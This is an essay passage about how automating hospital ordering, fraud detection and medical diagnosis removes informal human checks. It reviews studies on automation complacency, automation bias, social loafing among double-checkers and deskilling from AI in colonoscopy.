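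When orders were written on paper, a doctor who wanted an antibiotic for a patient first had to find the patient's chart. The doctor wrote the order on the next blank page, signed it, set a flag on the chart to signal a new order, and put the chart where the clerks would look. If the order was urgent, the doctor also told the nurse. In a hospital like those in Boston, a unit secretary then copied the order onto a medication sheet, and a nurse checked the copy. A pharmacist read the order and phoned if the writing was unclear or something was missing. Finally, a nurse gave the drug.

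With order entry, the doctor logs in, picks the patient, chooses the drug and dose from menus, looks over the order and sends it.

| Step | Who saw the order on paper | Who sees it with order entry |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the order | The doctor, usually on the ward with nurses and clerks around | The doctor, at any computer |
| Passing it on | The clerk who picked up the flagged chart | Nobody |
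| Copying it | The clerk, then the nurse who inspected the copy | Nobody |
| Clearing up unclear writing | Nurses and pharmacists, who phoned the doctor | Seldom anyone, since the order is legible and complete |
| Dispensing the drug | The pharmacist | The pharmacist |
| Giving the drug | The nurse | The nurse |

The clerk is no longer involved, and most of the phone calls about handwriting stop. Miller and colleagues point out that those calls wasted everyone's time, but a pharmacist who called to ask whether a digit was a 1 or a 7 could also ask why the patient needed the drug. The pharmacist and the nurse who gives the drug are still involved, and pharmacists and nurses made nearly all the interceptions in Boston. The Boston figures don't separate the errors nurses caught while inspecting a copy from those they caught at the bedside.

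The doctor may also leave the ward. Dykstra (2003), in *Computerized Physician Order Entry and Communication*, quotes hospital staff who missed having doctors around to ask. But he found that poor communication more often led to extra effort to avoid errors, such as phone calls about small things, than to errors themselves. Error rates alone may therefore understate the loss.

Abramson and Kaushal (2011), in *Situational (Un)Awareness*, discuss a case in which staff didn't make the extra effort needed to catch an error. A 75-year-old man came into hospital on a Tuesday evening with a dangerous infection of the bile ducts. At 8 pm a doctor ordered an intravenous antibiotic through the computer, and the software scheduled the first dose for midnight, its next standard time. The pharmacist thought four hours was too long to wait and changed the time to 9 pm, but the software scheduled the dose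 for 9 pm on Wednesday, and the pharmacist didn't notice. Nurses from two shifts looked after the man without asking why he was getting no antibiotic. The senior doctor discovered the missed treatment on the Wednesday morning round.

The trouble began when the pharmacist saw a real problem and the attempt to fix it went wrong. Abramson and Kaushal think the patient would probably have got his antibiotic if the doctor had told the nurse about the plan. They also suspect that the nurses trusted the screen too much, a question of attention that belongs under complacency. A paper order could also have gone astray, and one case can't show which system loses more doses. But the case does support a warning from Miller and colleagues, who build electronic ordering software and still consider it essential that doctors tell staff about urgent orders in person.

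### The daily chest X-ray

Joan Ash, a researcher at Oregon Health & Science University, led a team that visited five American hospitals with order entry software in 2004 and 2005. The team spent 390 hours watching 142 people work and formally interviewed 32. *Some unintended consequences of clinical decision support systems* (2007) draws on this project and analyses 47 examples of problems with the advice and rules built into such software. One theme was that human roles were eliminated or shifted. An interviewee said the hospital had underestimated the clerks' "gatekeeper function". After the hospital automated ordering, daily chest X-rays continued indefinitely.

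Before automation, a clerk presumably had to arrange each day's X-ray, and at some point would have asked whether the doctor still wanted it. The clerk could do this without knowing how to read an X-ray, just by remembering that the order had been running for a week. After automation, the order continued with no effort from anyone until a doctor remembered to stop it.

This is one remark from one hospital, and nobody reported how many X-rays it involved. An unnecessary chest X-ray does little harm by itself, though the cost and the disturbance to the patient add up. A hospital can easily fix the problem by programming such orders to expire after a few days. But somebody has to notice it first, and this hospital learned what the clerks had been doing only after they stopped.

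Hospitals do write such questions into software. *Reducing unnecessary testing in a CPOE system* (Levick, Stern and colleagues, 2013) describes an alert that a Pennsylvania hospital network added because doctors were ordering a blood test too often. Results for imaging are mixed. *Beyond Imaging Overuse*, a 2026 review, cites one trial in which advice on the ordering screen raised the share of appropriate CT and MRI orders from 77.0% to 80.1%, and another in which such advice had no significant effect on inappropriate requests.

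Ash, Sittig and colleagues also tried to find out how common such side effects were. For *The Extent and Importance of Unintended Consequences* (2007), they phoned every American hospital they could identify that used order entry, and interviewed a representative at 176 of them. Of those who answered the question about communication, 84% rated the changes in it as moderately to very important. The researchers use "illusion of communication" to mean the belief that entering information ensures the right person will see it and act on it. Some respondents also said that prescribers now did ordering and paperwork that support staff used to do.

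The survey relied on one person's opinion per hospital, and its questions covered both welcome and unwelcome changes. Only 47% rated new kinds of errors as moderately to very important. The 84% figure is good evidence that order entry changed how staff communicate almost everywhere, but it doesn't show that more errors got through as a result.

### Pharmacists who talked to doctors more

Automation can give people more reason to contact each other. For *The impact of computerised physician order entry and clinical decision support*, Pontefract, Coleman and colleagues (2018) held four focus groups with 16 pharmacists and 11 doctors at hospitals in Birmingham and London. On paper charts, the pharmacists used to correct small things themselves, for example by writing in an extra time of day. The order entry software didn't allow that, so they had to contact the doctor, and they thought they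 intervened more often than before.

Many of these conversations dealt with errors that the new software had helped to cause. When a doctor picks a drug, the system proposes a standard order, and a doctor in a hurry may accept it even though the patient takes a different dose at home. One Birmingham doctor estimated that 30 to 40% of the pharmacists' messages were about doses that differed from the standard one.

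The Birmingham software let pharmacists attach a message to a prescription for a doctor to read later. The doctors liked not having someone stand over them, and the pharmacists could see which requests were still open. But a doctor who read a message at night often couldn't tell whether a colleague had made a mistake or had changed the dose on purpose, because the reasons were missing from the notes. Some left such requests for someone who knew the patient. The pharmacist had noticed the fault and spoken up, but the warning failed at the last of the four steps. Pontefract and colleagues also cite an earlier study at a large British hospital, where doctors acted on only a small share of the pharmacists' electronic requests, and often late.

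The London software had no such messages, so the pharmacists there had to discuss each request with a doctor in person. This took more of the doctors' time but let both sides explain themselves. Participants at both hospitals thought a two-way conversation was better for discussing a decision. Messaging made communication more convenient but also seems to have made it easier to put off, though the comparison is limited because only two London doctors took part.

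### Errors that order entry prevents

Order entry also has large benefits. Nobody has to decipher handwriting, and the software can require a dose and a frequency and check the order against the patient's allergies and other drugs. *Effect of computerized physician order entry and a team intervention* (1998) describes a test at Brigham and Women's, one of the two hospitals in the Boston study. Serious medication errors that nobody intercepted before they reached the patient fell by 55%. This count reflects both the errors that software prevents and the catches that clerks no longer make. Injuries from preventable errors fell by only 17%, a drop that could have been due to chance.

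Later studies mostly agree. Teryl Nuckols and colleagues pooled the available hospital studies in 2014 and found that computerized order entry was associated with about half as many medication errors and half as many preventable drug injuries as paper orders.

Halving the number of errors is enough to outweigh even a severe loss of checks. In the Boston study, doctors made 130 ordering errors and staff caught 63, so 67 got through. If software had prevented half of the 130, at most 65 could have got through, even if staff had caught none. In practice, nurses and pharmacists still catch some.

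But the average includes some bad results. *The impact of health information technology on prescribing errors in hospitals*, a systematic review, lists new errors that individual studies found after hospitals switched to order entry. Staff at one American hospital reported 23 errors caused by order entry, including duplicate orders and allergy errors. In a British children's unit, someone typed in a date of birth and the prescription ended up with the wrong patient. Shulman, Singer and colleagues (2005), in *Medication errors*, compared handwriting with order entry in a London intensive care unit, where the software gave no advice on doses. According to the review, overdose errors rose there, and some were potentially fatal.

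Most of these studies compare a hospital before and after the change, when other things may have changed too. Hernandez, Majoul and colleagues (2015), in *An Observational Study of the Impact of a Computerized Physician Order Entry*, studied a surgical unit in Paris that combined order entry with pharmacists' checks of the orders, so the study can't separate the software's effect from the pharmacists'.

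A study on an Iranian hospital's newborn ward came close to testing whether an extra person helps catch errors. At first, junior doctors typed their own orders for antibiotics and anticonvulsants, and a nurse countersigned them. Later, the doctors wrote orders on paper, nurses typed them in, and the doctors countersigned. Kazemi, Fors and colleagues (2010) report in *Physician Order Entry Or Nurse Order Entry?* that the share of prescribed drugs with an uncaught dosing error fell from 12.8% to 7.6% after the change.

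The nurses didn't catch more errors in the second period. Staff caught 12 errors in the first period and 11 in the second. But the doctors accepted 68% of the software's dose warnings in the second period, up from 44% in the first. Kazemi and colleagues suggest that doctors paid more attention to the warnings when they no longer had to do the typing. The two periods were months apart, and the doctors were still in training, so experience may explain some of the improvement.

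The Iranian figures are much lower than Boston's 48%. Of the errors that the software's warnings didn't stop, staff caught about 4% in the first period and 6% in the second. The methods differ, since Kazemi and colleagues worked from records and would have missed corrections that left no trace. But they also describe a strict hierarchy with nurses at the bottom, and the doctors had insisted that the nurses shouldn't see the warnings. A nurse who types an order without the authority or the information to question it adds little protection.

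Order entry very probably prevents more medication errors than it causes. Nobody seems to have measured separately how many errors go uncaught because a clerk no longer handles the order. The evidence is weaker for orders other than drugs, and a hospital could easily have fewer overdoses but more unnecessary X-rays.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

A public office can also remove people from a process and learn later what they had contributed. In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using software called MiDAS to look for fraud in unemployment claims. Before then, employees investigated discrepancies between what claimants and employers had reported, and decided whether a claimant had lied. MiDAS did much of this without them. It sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire and could rule that the claim was fraudulent if the claimant did not answer within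 ten days. The agency then demanded repayment plus a penalty of four times the amount, and could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

This system made decisions rather than giving advice, so the state could accuse someone without any employee agreeing. Michigan also removed a formal check, because the employees the system replaced had a duty to review the cases. But their work also put them in contact with claimants and employers, which could have revealed the ordinary explanations behind many of the discrepancies. For instance, a phone call would have cleared up the kind of discrepancy the software sometimes created by spreading a person's earnings evenly over a three-month period. Someone who worked in January, lost the job and claimed benefits in March could then appear to have earned wages while claiming.

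The state later reviewed the findings from October 2013 to August 2015. The software had made 40,195 of them alone, and 85% of those were wrong. An earlier review of 22,427 cases had put that figure at 93%. Employees had played some part in another 22,589 findings, of which 44% were wrong. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the gap doesn't show exactly how much the employees helped. Even with employees involved, the error rate was high, perhaps because people who deal with a case that software has already marked as suspicious do little more than pass it along.

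Michigan stopped letting the software make fraud findings by itself in 2015. The state reversed tens of thousands of findings, refunded about $21 million, and in 2022 agreed to a $20 million settlement with people it had wrongly accused. The case is a warning about the extreme in which software's answer takes effect without anyone reading it. An automated adviser leaves the decision to a person, who at least has a chance to check the answer.

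### Clerks who said no

Gatekeepers also turn away people they should have let through. A clerk who questions a daily X-ray may discourage a doctor who has a good reason to order one, and a receptionist who thinks a patient is exaggerating can delay a drug the patient needs. People who have had to argue with an official over a form may be glad to use a website instead.

The harm a clerk's checks do depends a great deal on whether the clerk asks about suspicious requests or refuses them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a clerk handles 1,000 requests, 20 of them bad, and suspects eight of the bad ones and 29 of the 980 sound ones. If the clerk only asks about them, the office makes 37 phone calls and stops eight bad requests, which is worthwhile wherever a bad request can hurt someone. If the clerk refuses all 37, 29 people go without something they were entitled to. Automating the job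 removes both the catches and the refusals, and whether that is an improvement depends on how often the clerk used to refuse.

Clerks also treat some patients differently from others. At Dale, receptionists told patients that the practice didn't take prescription requests by phone, but Swinglehurst and colleagues saw them make exceptions for care-home staff and for elderly people who wanted elastic stockings. All four practices had a quick route for urgent requests that none of their leaflets mentioned, so a patient who knew to say a request was urgent got their prescription sooner than one who had read the leaflet and waited two days. Receptionists who are free to make exceptions like these, which seem kind, can also favour the patients they like.

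Software can apply the same rule to everyone, which is an advantage if the rule is right. Michigan's software applied its rules consistently and wrongly accused tens of thousands of people. A bad rule in software harms everyone it applies to, not just the people one biased clerk deals with, until someone outside complains loudly enough. But one rule is easier to correct than the habits of several hundred clerks.

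Beech had found a fairly good compromise using a photocopied slip. When a request looked odd, the receptionist ticked the reason on the slip, sometimes suggested what to do, and passed it to a doctor. This let the receptionist raise a doubt while the doctor made the decision, and the receptionist often learned something from the doctor's reply. If anyone kept and counted them, slips like these could also show whether staff question some patients more often than others.

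## Why people who are still present notice less

The nurses who never asked about the missing antibiotic were still on the ward, looking after the patient. People who can see a plan may look at it less closely because a machine produced or approved it.

Psychologists use the term "automation complacency" for watching an automated system less closely because it usually works, as when a driver stops reading road signs because the satnav has been right all day. "Automation bias" means following an automated recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it, or missing a problem because the system didn't flag it. An example is a driver who reads a "road closed" sign and follows the satnav anyway.

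### Limited attention

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on both and concluded that attention is central to each. People can attend closely to only a few things at once, so someone with several jobs gives most attention to the one that seems to need it, and a machine that has worked all morning doesn't seem to need any. Each time the person skips a check and nothing goes wrong, skipping the next one feels safer, so the person is busy with something else when the machine fails.

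How complacent people become about a machine depends on what else they have to do, as well as on the machine's record. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh showed this in 1993 with a flight simulation in which people steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engines. People caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when it kept switching between high and low. People who only had to watch the engines caught nearly all the failures. Someone with a full inbox who glances at a colleague's AI-written plan is most like the people who caught a third.

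Automation bias arises when someone has a particular decision to make. It can lead to an omission error, in which a person misses a problem because the machine gave no alert, or a commission error, in which a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine. A machine's good record strengthens this bias too. The bias also tends to be stronger when a machine recommends an action than when it only displays the evidence, because the person has an answer before starting to think. Parasuraman and Manzey found both complacency and bias in experts as well as beginners.

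### Students who knew the aid made mistakes

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students on a simple flight simulator. The students used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The experimenters told these students that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and the map were always right.

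Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of those six, compared with 0.2 for students who had never had one. On six other events, the aid gave a wrong instruction that the instruments contradicted. Students with the aid followed an average of 3.9 of these instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

On average, they underestimated the aid, believing it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. A general warning that an adviser makes mistakes isn't enough to make people check it.

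*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output. Each doctor worked through six written cases with advice from ChatGPT available. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73% for diagnostic accuracy, compared with 85% for the others.

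Rosbach and colleagues (2025) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI. The AI made the experts more accurate overall, but wrong advice overturned initially correct estimates at a rate of 7%. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, though it seemed to make the resulting errors bigger. Being rushed may therefore matter less than having to watch something else at the same time.

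The students, doctors and pathologists all made their decisions alone, so they resemble the person with a plan more than a colleague looking at it. These experiments show that a machine's advice can lead a trained person to a different conclusion than they would otherwise have reached, but not how carefully a colleague would look at the resulting plan.

### Adding a second person

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) then tested whether a second person helps by comparing two-person crews with people working alone. They also varied participants' training and whether participants were prompted to verify the aid's instructions. Crews were as likely as individuals to fail to respond to unannounced events and to follow wrong instructions.

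The two-person crews did surprisingly badly, no better than one person alone. The students in the earlier experiment missed about 41% of the unannounced events. If two people with that miss rate worked independently, both would miss the same event only about 17% of the time.

One reason may be social loafing, which is putting in less effort when a task is shared with others or with a machine. Cymek tested this in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), with two experiments in which people did several tasks at once, including cross-checking an automated process either alone or with a partner. Those who had a partner and expected only the team's result to count made fewer cross-checks and found 25% fewer automation failures than people working alone. Even with both partners' findings combined, the teams did no better than one person.

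A little loafing can cancel most of the benefit of having a partner. Suppose someone working alone catches 80% of failures, and each member of a pair catches 60%, which is a quarter less. If the two work independently, together they catch 84%, so the second person adds only four percentage points. If they tend to miss the same failures, even that gain can disappear.

People also loaf when their partner is human. Cymek and Manzey (2022) had people check the quality of chemical products after someone else had checked them. When the first checker made almost no errors, the second checked less and less, and missed more of the remaining defects than people who worked alone. A very reliable colleague can therefore make someone less careful, as a very reliable machine can, but a single machine can affect everyone who uses it.

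### Inspecting circuit boards after a robot

In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) gave the checker a robot partner. They analysed the work of 42 students who searched pictures of circuit boards for scratches, cracked components and soldering faults. Each picture was blurred except for a small square that the student moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of the board the student uncovered and for how long.

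Some students worked alone to inspect 320 boards for defects. The others double-checked the same boards after a robot had supposedly inspected and marked them. The robot's marks were all correct on the first 240 boards, but on the last 80 it missed five of the 24 defects. The students working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five, and the students working after the robot found 3.3.

Both groups uncovered almost the entire surface of the boards, took their time and rated their own effort as high. The researchers suggest that the students in the robot group moved the square over the defects without paying full attention to what was in it. In Cymek's 2018 experiments, by contrast, people with a partner looked less often. An employer can detect less frequent checking from a log of who opened which record, but can't use the log to identify a pharmacist who opens every order and takes in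 very little of it.

In an earlier study, Mosier, Skitka and Heers put airline pilots through simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Afterwards, the pilots tended to "remember" evidence they had expected to see but that had never appeared. Someone with a false memory like this would honestly report that they had checked.

The two groups in the circuit-board study could have got different results even if they were trying equally hard. The students working alone may have had more practice, because by the time the robot missed anything, they had searched for 72 defects without help, while the others had seen 72 that were already marked. Unmarked defects were also extremely rare for the robot group, and Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people searching images miss rare targets more often, even when working alone.

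For an onlooker, it may not matter much which explanation is right. A good adviser makes bad plans rare, so colleagues who look at its plans have little reason to expect a fault and little practice at finding one. (Whether they eventually lose the ability to recognise a fault is a separate question.)

The evidence that people loaf when they work with robots is still limited. The result is based on five defects per student. In an earlier experiment (Onnasch and Panayotidis, 2020), people filled gift bags with cotton balls while working alone, with another person or with a robot. Those working with the robot tended to report the least effort, but they filled as many bags as the others and made no more mistakes.

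If the drop from 4.2 to 3.3 carried over to the invented example in the first section, n, the chance that an onlooker notices the fault, would fall by about a fifth. Four contacts would then stop about 39% of bad plans instead of 48%. To leave the plan-holder no worse off, the adviser would need only a modest cut in the rate of bad plans, from 10% to about 8.6%. It had to cut the rate to 6.1% when three of the four contacts disappeared. If these numbers are even roughly right, inattentive onlookers are a smaller problem than absent ones.

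Unlike informal onlookers, the checkers in these experiments had all been assigned to check. An onlooker may already be paying so little attention that a machine's approval makes hardly any difference. But the conditions known to increase loafing fit onlookers quite well. According to Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch's summary of earlier research, people loaf more when nobody can evaluate their contribution, when their partner does well and when their own work seems redundant. All three conditions apply, for example, to someone reading a colleague's AI-written itinerary over lunch.

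### The 39 pills

In 2013 a hospital of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) gave a teenager about 39 antibiotic pills when the correct dose was one. Robert Wachter, a senior doctor at UCSF, interviewed the staff involved and centred his book *The Digital Doctor* on the case. He says in UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015) that he considered the hospital's computer system the best money could buy.

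The patient was a 16-year-old with a rare immune disorder who had come in for a colonoscopy. He already took one pill of the antibiotic, Septra, twice a day at home.

According to *Wachter's Digital Doctor explores the dark side of health IT* (Salber, 2015), the error began when the pharmacist asked the doctor to change her original order to 160 milligrams, the amount in one pill. She typed 160, but the software kept the unit from the previous entry, milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The order was now for 160 milligrams per kilogram the boy weighed, which the software converted to 38½ pills. It also showed her an alert, which she ignored. The number on her screen was the one the pharmacist had asked for, so she had no particular reason to doubt it.

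The order then went back to the pharmacist. Wachter explains in *The Pharmacist*, a chapter of his book, that this pharmacist had to approve every drug order for the children's wards before it could go to a nurse. He was expecting a corrected order for 160, and the order that arrived was for 160. The software showed him an alert as well, which he also ignored. In Lean Blog's *Bob Wachter on The Digital Doctor, Patient Safety, and Lean in Healthcare* (2015), Wachter says the pharmacist was working with three others in a room the size of a motorhome, with alerts coming up on every other medication. In a talk reported by Seegert in *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine*, Wachter said that everyone involved saw what they expected to see. They saw that the number was right and missed the unit.

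Next, a robot packed the pills. Wachter thinks a pharmacy technician pouring them out of a jar in the past would have stopped about halfway and asked the pharmacist what was going on. Like the clerks who copied orders, that technician could have noticed the error without knowing much about the drug.

The nurse had worked at the hospital for ten months and was filling in on an unfamiliar ward. The dose did seem like a lot to her, and she thought of asking the head nurse, but the head nurse was busy, according to The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor's office* (2016). Wachter adds that she didn't want to look dumb. She also knew that a doctor and a pharmacist had already approved the order, and she believed her barcode scanner would settle whether the dose was right.

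The nurse scanned the first pill, and the scanner confirmed that the dose was 39. But the scanner could only compare the pills with the order. It could not check whether the order made sense, so it would have confirmed any dose that the doctor and pharmacist had approved. The nurse wondered whether the boy was in a research programme, then gave him the pills, and he swallowed them all. His mother had told him he would probably have to take a lot of pills before the procedure, so he also had an explanation for the number.

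Hours later he had a major seizure and stopped breathing. He spent about an extra week in intensive care and survived.

The order had passed a doctor, a pharmacist, a nurse and a scanner, but each relied on something from an earlier stage. The doctor typed the pharmacist's number, the pharmacist recognised his own number, and the scanner matched the pills to the order that both of them had approved. Nobody compared the order with the boy's usual dose, which would have exposed the error. The alerts could have exposed it too, but the staff had stopped reading them after seeing so many pointless ones.

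The nurse noticed that something might be wrong, but the scanner gave her a reason to drop her doubt. In the Boston hospitals, nurses caught most of the doctors' errors that anyone caught, and many of those catches must have begun with a similar doubt. If a machine's confirmation settles the doubt, a nurse may never raise it with another person.

Wachter reconstructed this single case from interviews with people who already knew how it had ended. A nurse on an unfamiliar ward might have given the pills even without a scanner, because junior staff kept quiet about odd orders long before hospitals had barcodes. Wachter believes computers have made hospitals much safer overall.

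### Is it wrong to rely on a machine that is usually right?

Relying on a good system is often sensible, and Skitka's students did better because they relied on theirs. On the 88 events where the aid worked, students with the aid responded correctly to 83 on average, compared with 72 for those without it. The aid misled its users on many of the other 12 events, but they still scored 88.7 out of 100 overall, compared with 83.7 for students without it.

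That comparison treats all errors as equally bad. By subtraction, the students gave about eleven more correct responses with the aid where it worked and about six fewer where it didn't. If each error it caused had done twice as much harm as each error it prevented, the students would have been better off without it. Judging a machine that prevents a hundred misread labels but lets through one 39-fold overdose also requires weighing the harm from each error, which an average error rate doesn't measure.

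A checker also has limited time. Suppose checking a plan takes five minutes and always reveals any fault. If one plan in ten is bad, the checker finds a bad plan every 50 minutes on average. If a good adviser reduces the rate to one in a thousand, finding each bad plan takes more than 83 hours. That is too long to spend preventing a wasted bus fare, but a hospital might well spend that long preventing a death. So people can reasonably check less as plans improve, as long as they consider how much harm a bad plan could do.

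The nurse had already done the hard part, which was noticing something odd. Asking a colleague about it would have taken a moment, not 83 hours or even five minutes. Following up a doubt that someone already has takes far less time than checking every order thoroughly, so the case for relying on the machine is much weaker once a person has noticed a possible problem.

It is also weaker for a second checker than for the person who makes the decision. A doctor who usually accepts good advice will make better decisions on average. A second checker can only help when the first decision was wrong, so one who always accepts it contributes nothing. A hospital could reasonably decide that such a check isn't worth its cost and abolish it. Keeping the check in name only is worse, because other people continue to rely on it. The nurse in San Francisco was reassured by two approvals from people who hadn't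 noticed the unit.

### What training, accountability and known errors change

In the study of crews and individuals, Skitka and colleagues found that training people about automation bias reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed, but not the number of events they missed when the aid gave no alert. That makes sense, since people can check an instruction when they receive it. To catch an event without an alert, they would have to keep watching everything, which the aid was supposed to spare them.

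Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias. In a trial in Pakistan, doctors had 20 hours of training and still did worse when given faulty advice. But every doctor had the training, so the trial doesn't show how much worse they would have done without it.

People seem to learn more from seeing a machine fail than from hearing that it can. Skitka's students knew that their aid was imperfect and even overestimated how often it failed. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), some engineering students experienced failures of a diagnostic aid during training, while others only heard that failures could happen. Those who had experienced failures later checked the aid's diagnoses more carefully, though still not completely. People may use a very reliable adviser for months without seeing it fail.

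The effect of accountability depends on what people are accountable for and whether they believe they are accountable. Mosier and colleagues tried to make pilots feel accountable, but this made no significant difference to their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in a separate experiment that making students accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions reduced both omission and commission errors.

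*Redundant Automation Monitoring* has the clearest result on paired checkers. When people with a partner expected feedback on their own performance, they monitored the automation about as well as people working alone, and the pairs then did better than individuals. The feedback was due only after the experiment, so expecting it was enough to keep up their monitoring.

A factory can give its inspectors feedback by planting a few known defects and telling each inspector how many they found. A hospital could do something similar with pharmacists. This seems hard to do for a colleague who happens to glance at a plan on someone else's screen, because nobody knows what that colleague looked at or missed.

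## Whether people lose the skill to recognize a bad plan

An onlooker can study a plan and still miss the fault because they don't know enough to recognise it, as another tourist in Peru would have. If people who rely on AI advice end up knowing less, onlookers will notice fewer faults even when they pay attention.

Researchers call it "deskilling" when people lose an ability, or never acquire it, because a machine does the work. A radiologist may get worse at finding tumours after years of having a computer mark them. One who trained with the computer's marks may never have learned to find tumours without them. Both are easy to confuse with complacency, where people still have the skill but make less effort while the tool is there.

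A study can distinguish people who are making less effort, people whose skill has faded, and people who never learned the skill by switching the tool off, telling them it's off, and testing them. Those who were only making less effort should soon do as well as they used to. Those whose skill has faded will score below their earlier results until they practise again. Those who never learned have no earlier results, so researchers have to compare them with similar people who learned without the tool, ideally after assigning learners to the two groups at random.

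### Experienced doctors in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates get fewer cancers later. Newer equipment includes AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen during the procedure.

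Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using AI in colonoscopies in late 2021 as part of a trial. The AI turned on automatically on some dates and stayed off on others, so the doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. In the three months before the centres introduced the AI, the doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 they did without AI. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

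However, Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, partway through the study. The centres used the freed capacity to see more people from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The extra patients may have been less likely to have adenomas, for reasons that age and sex don't capture. Doctors may also have been more hurried because they were doing far more procedures.

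Chance could explain part of the drop too. The centres that started with the highest rates fell the most, and unusually high rates tend to fall on their own. By a rough calculation, about two-thirds of the missing detections came from the five women among the 19 doctors, whose combined rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%.

The detection rate with AI was also unexpectedly low. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the rate by about eight percentage points. In the Polish centres, the rate with AI was 25.3%, which is lower than the doctors' rate before AI was introduced. The difference could be due to chance. But if the later patients had fewer adenomas, that would explain it and some of the drop in the procedures without AI.

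Even if the drop is real, lost skill is a strange explanation for it. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced doctors are unlikely to change much in a few months. They use this argument to rule out ordinary drift over time, but the same reasoning makes it unlikely that the doctors forgot what an adenoma looks like. The researchers suspect that constant AI support left the doctors less motivated and less focused when they worked without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopies with AI. A doctor who carries that habit into colonoscopies without AI is making less effort, and could probably recover quickly.

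### Norway and Japan

Yuichi Mori, who worked on the Polish study, also worked on a Norwegian study better designed to detect lost skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors before, during and after their use of AI. Across 5,013 colonoscopies, they counted how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres wide.

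| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors did better with the AI. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no lasting gain or loss in either group. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a small lasting drop, but not one as large as the Polish doctors'. The result for the less experienced doctors is less certain, because on average they reached the last phase about two years into the study, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss. Three of them also did no more than 25 colonoscopies in that phase.

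The Norwegian study also ignored polyps smaller than 5 millimetres. If the Polish doctors mostly missed tiny adenomas, the same could have happened in Norway without affecting these figures. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy barely changed in Poland, which gives this some support. Pedersen and colleagues suggest another reason for the different results. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, and any harm may disappear once doctors stop using it. That would fit a change in effort better than a lost skill.

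A Japanese hospital that put AI in half of its examination rooms came closer to the Polish conditions. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4,712 colonoscopies performed there over three years. Detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who had started with high detection rates kept them. However, doctors could have improved for other reasons over three years, which could have masked a loss of skill.

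*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter to the journal, points out that in the same data, doctors in the rooms without AI found more of the larger adenomas and found invasive cancers at more than twice the rate. The letter suggests that the AI's marks distract doctors with tiny growths that matter less. Patients were not randomly assigned, so the rooms may have differed in other ways. But if the letter is right, doctors can miss the most dangerous growths even when their skills are intact and their detection rate looks excellent.

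A 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. A single study is weak evidence that experienced doctors lose their skills within months. A temporary drop while they use AI regularly remains plausible.

### People who learn with the tool

In one study, beginners who trained with AI later did better unaided than those who trained without it, although beginners could be more at risk because they have no old skill to fall back on. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three doctors who had learned colonoscopy with AI with three who had learned without it. Each then did 1,000 colonoscopies without AI. Those who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others.

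They also seem to have spent about a minute longer looking, although the times were missing for 38% of procedures. Orzeszko and colleagues think the frequent alerts during training had taught them to examine the bowel more closely. Although the study included 6,000 patients, it compared only three doctors with three others, so one unusually careful doctor could account for much of the gap.

The trainee still has to look at the spot the colonoscopy AI points to and decide, whereas a chatbot can do the whole task. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested what people learn when AI can do the whole task. They gave 52 programmers two short tasks that required Trio, a software library none of them had used before. Half, chosen at random, had access to an AI assistant that could write complete solutions. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI.

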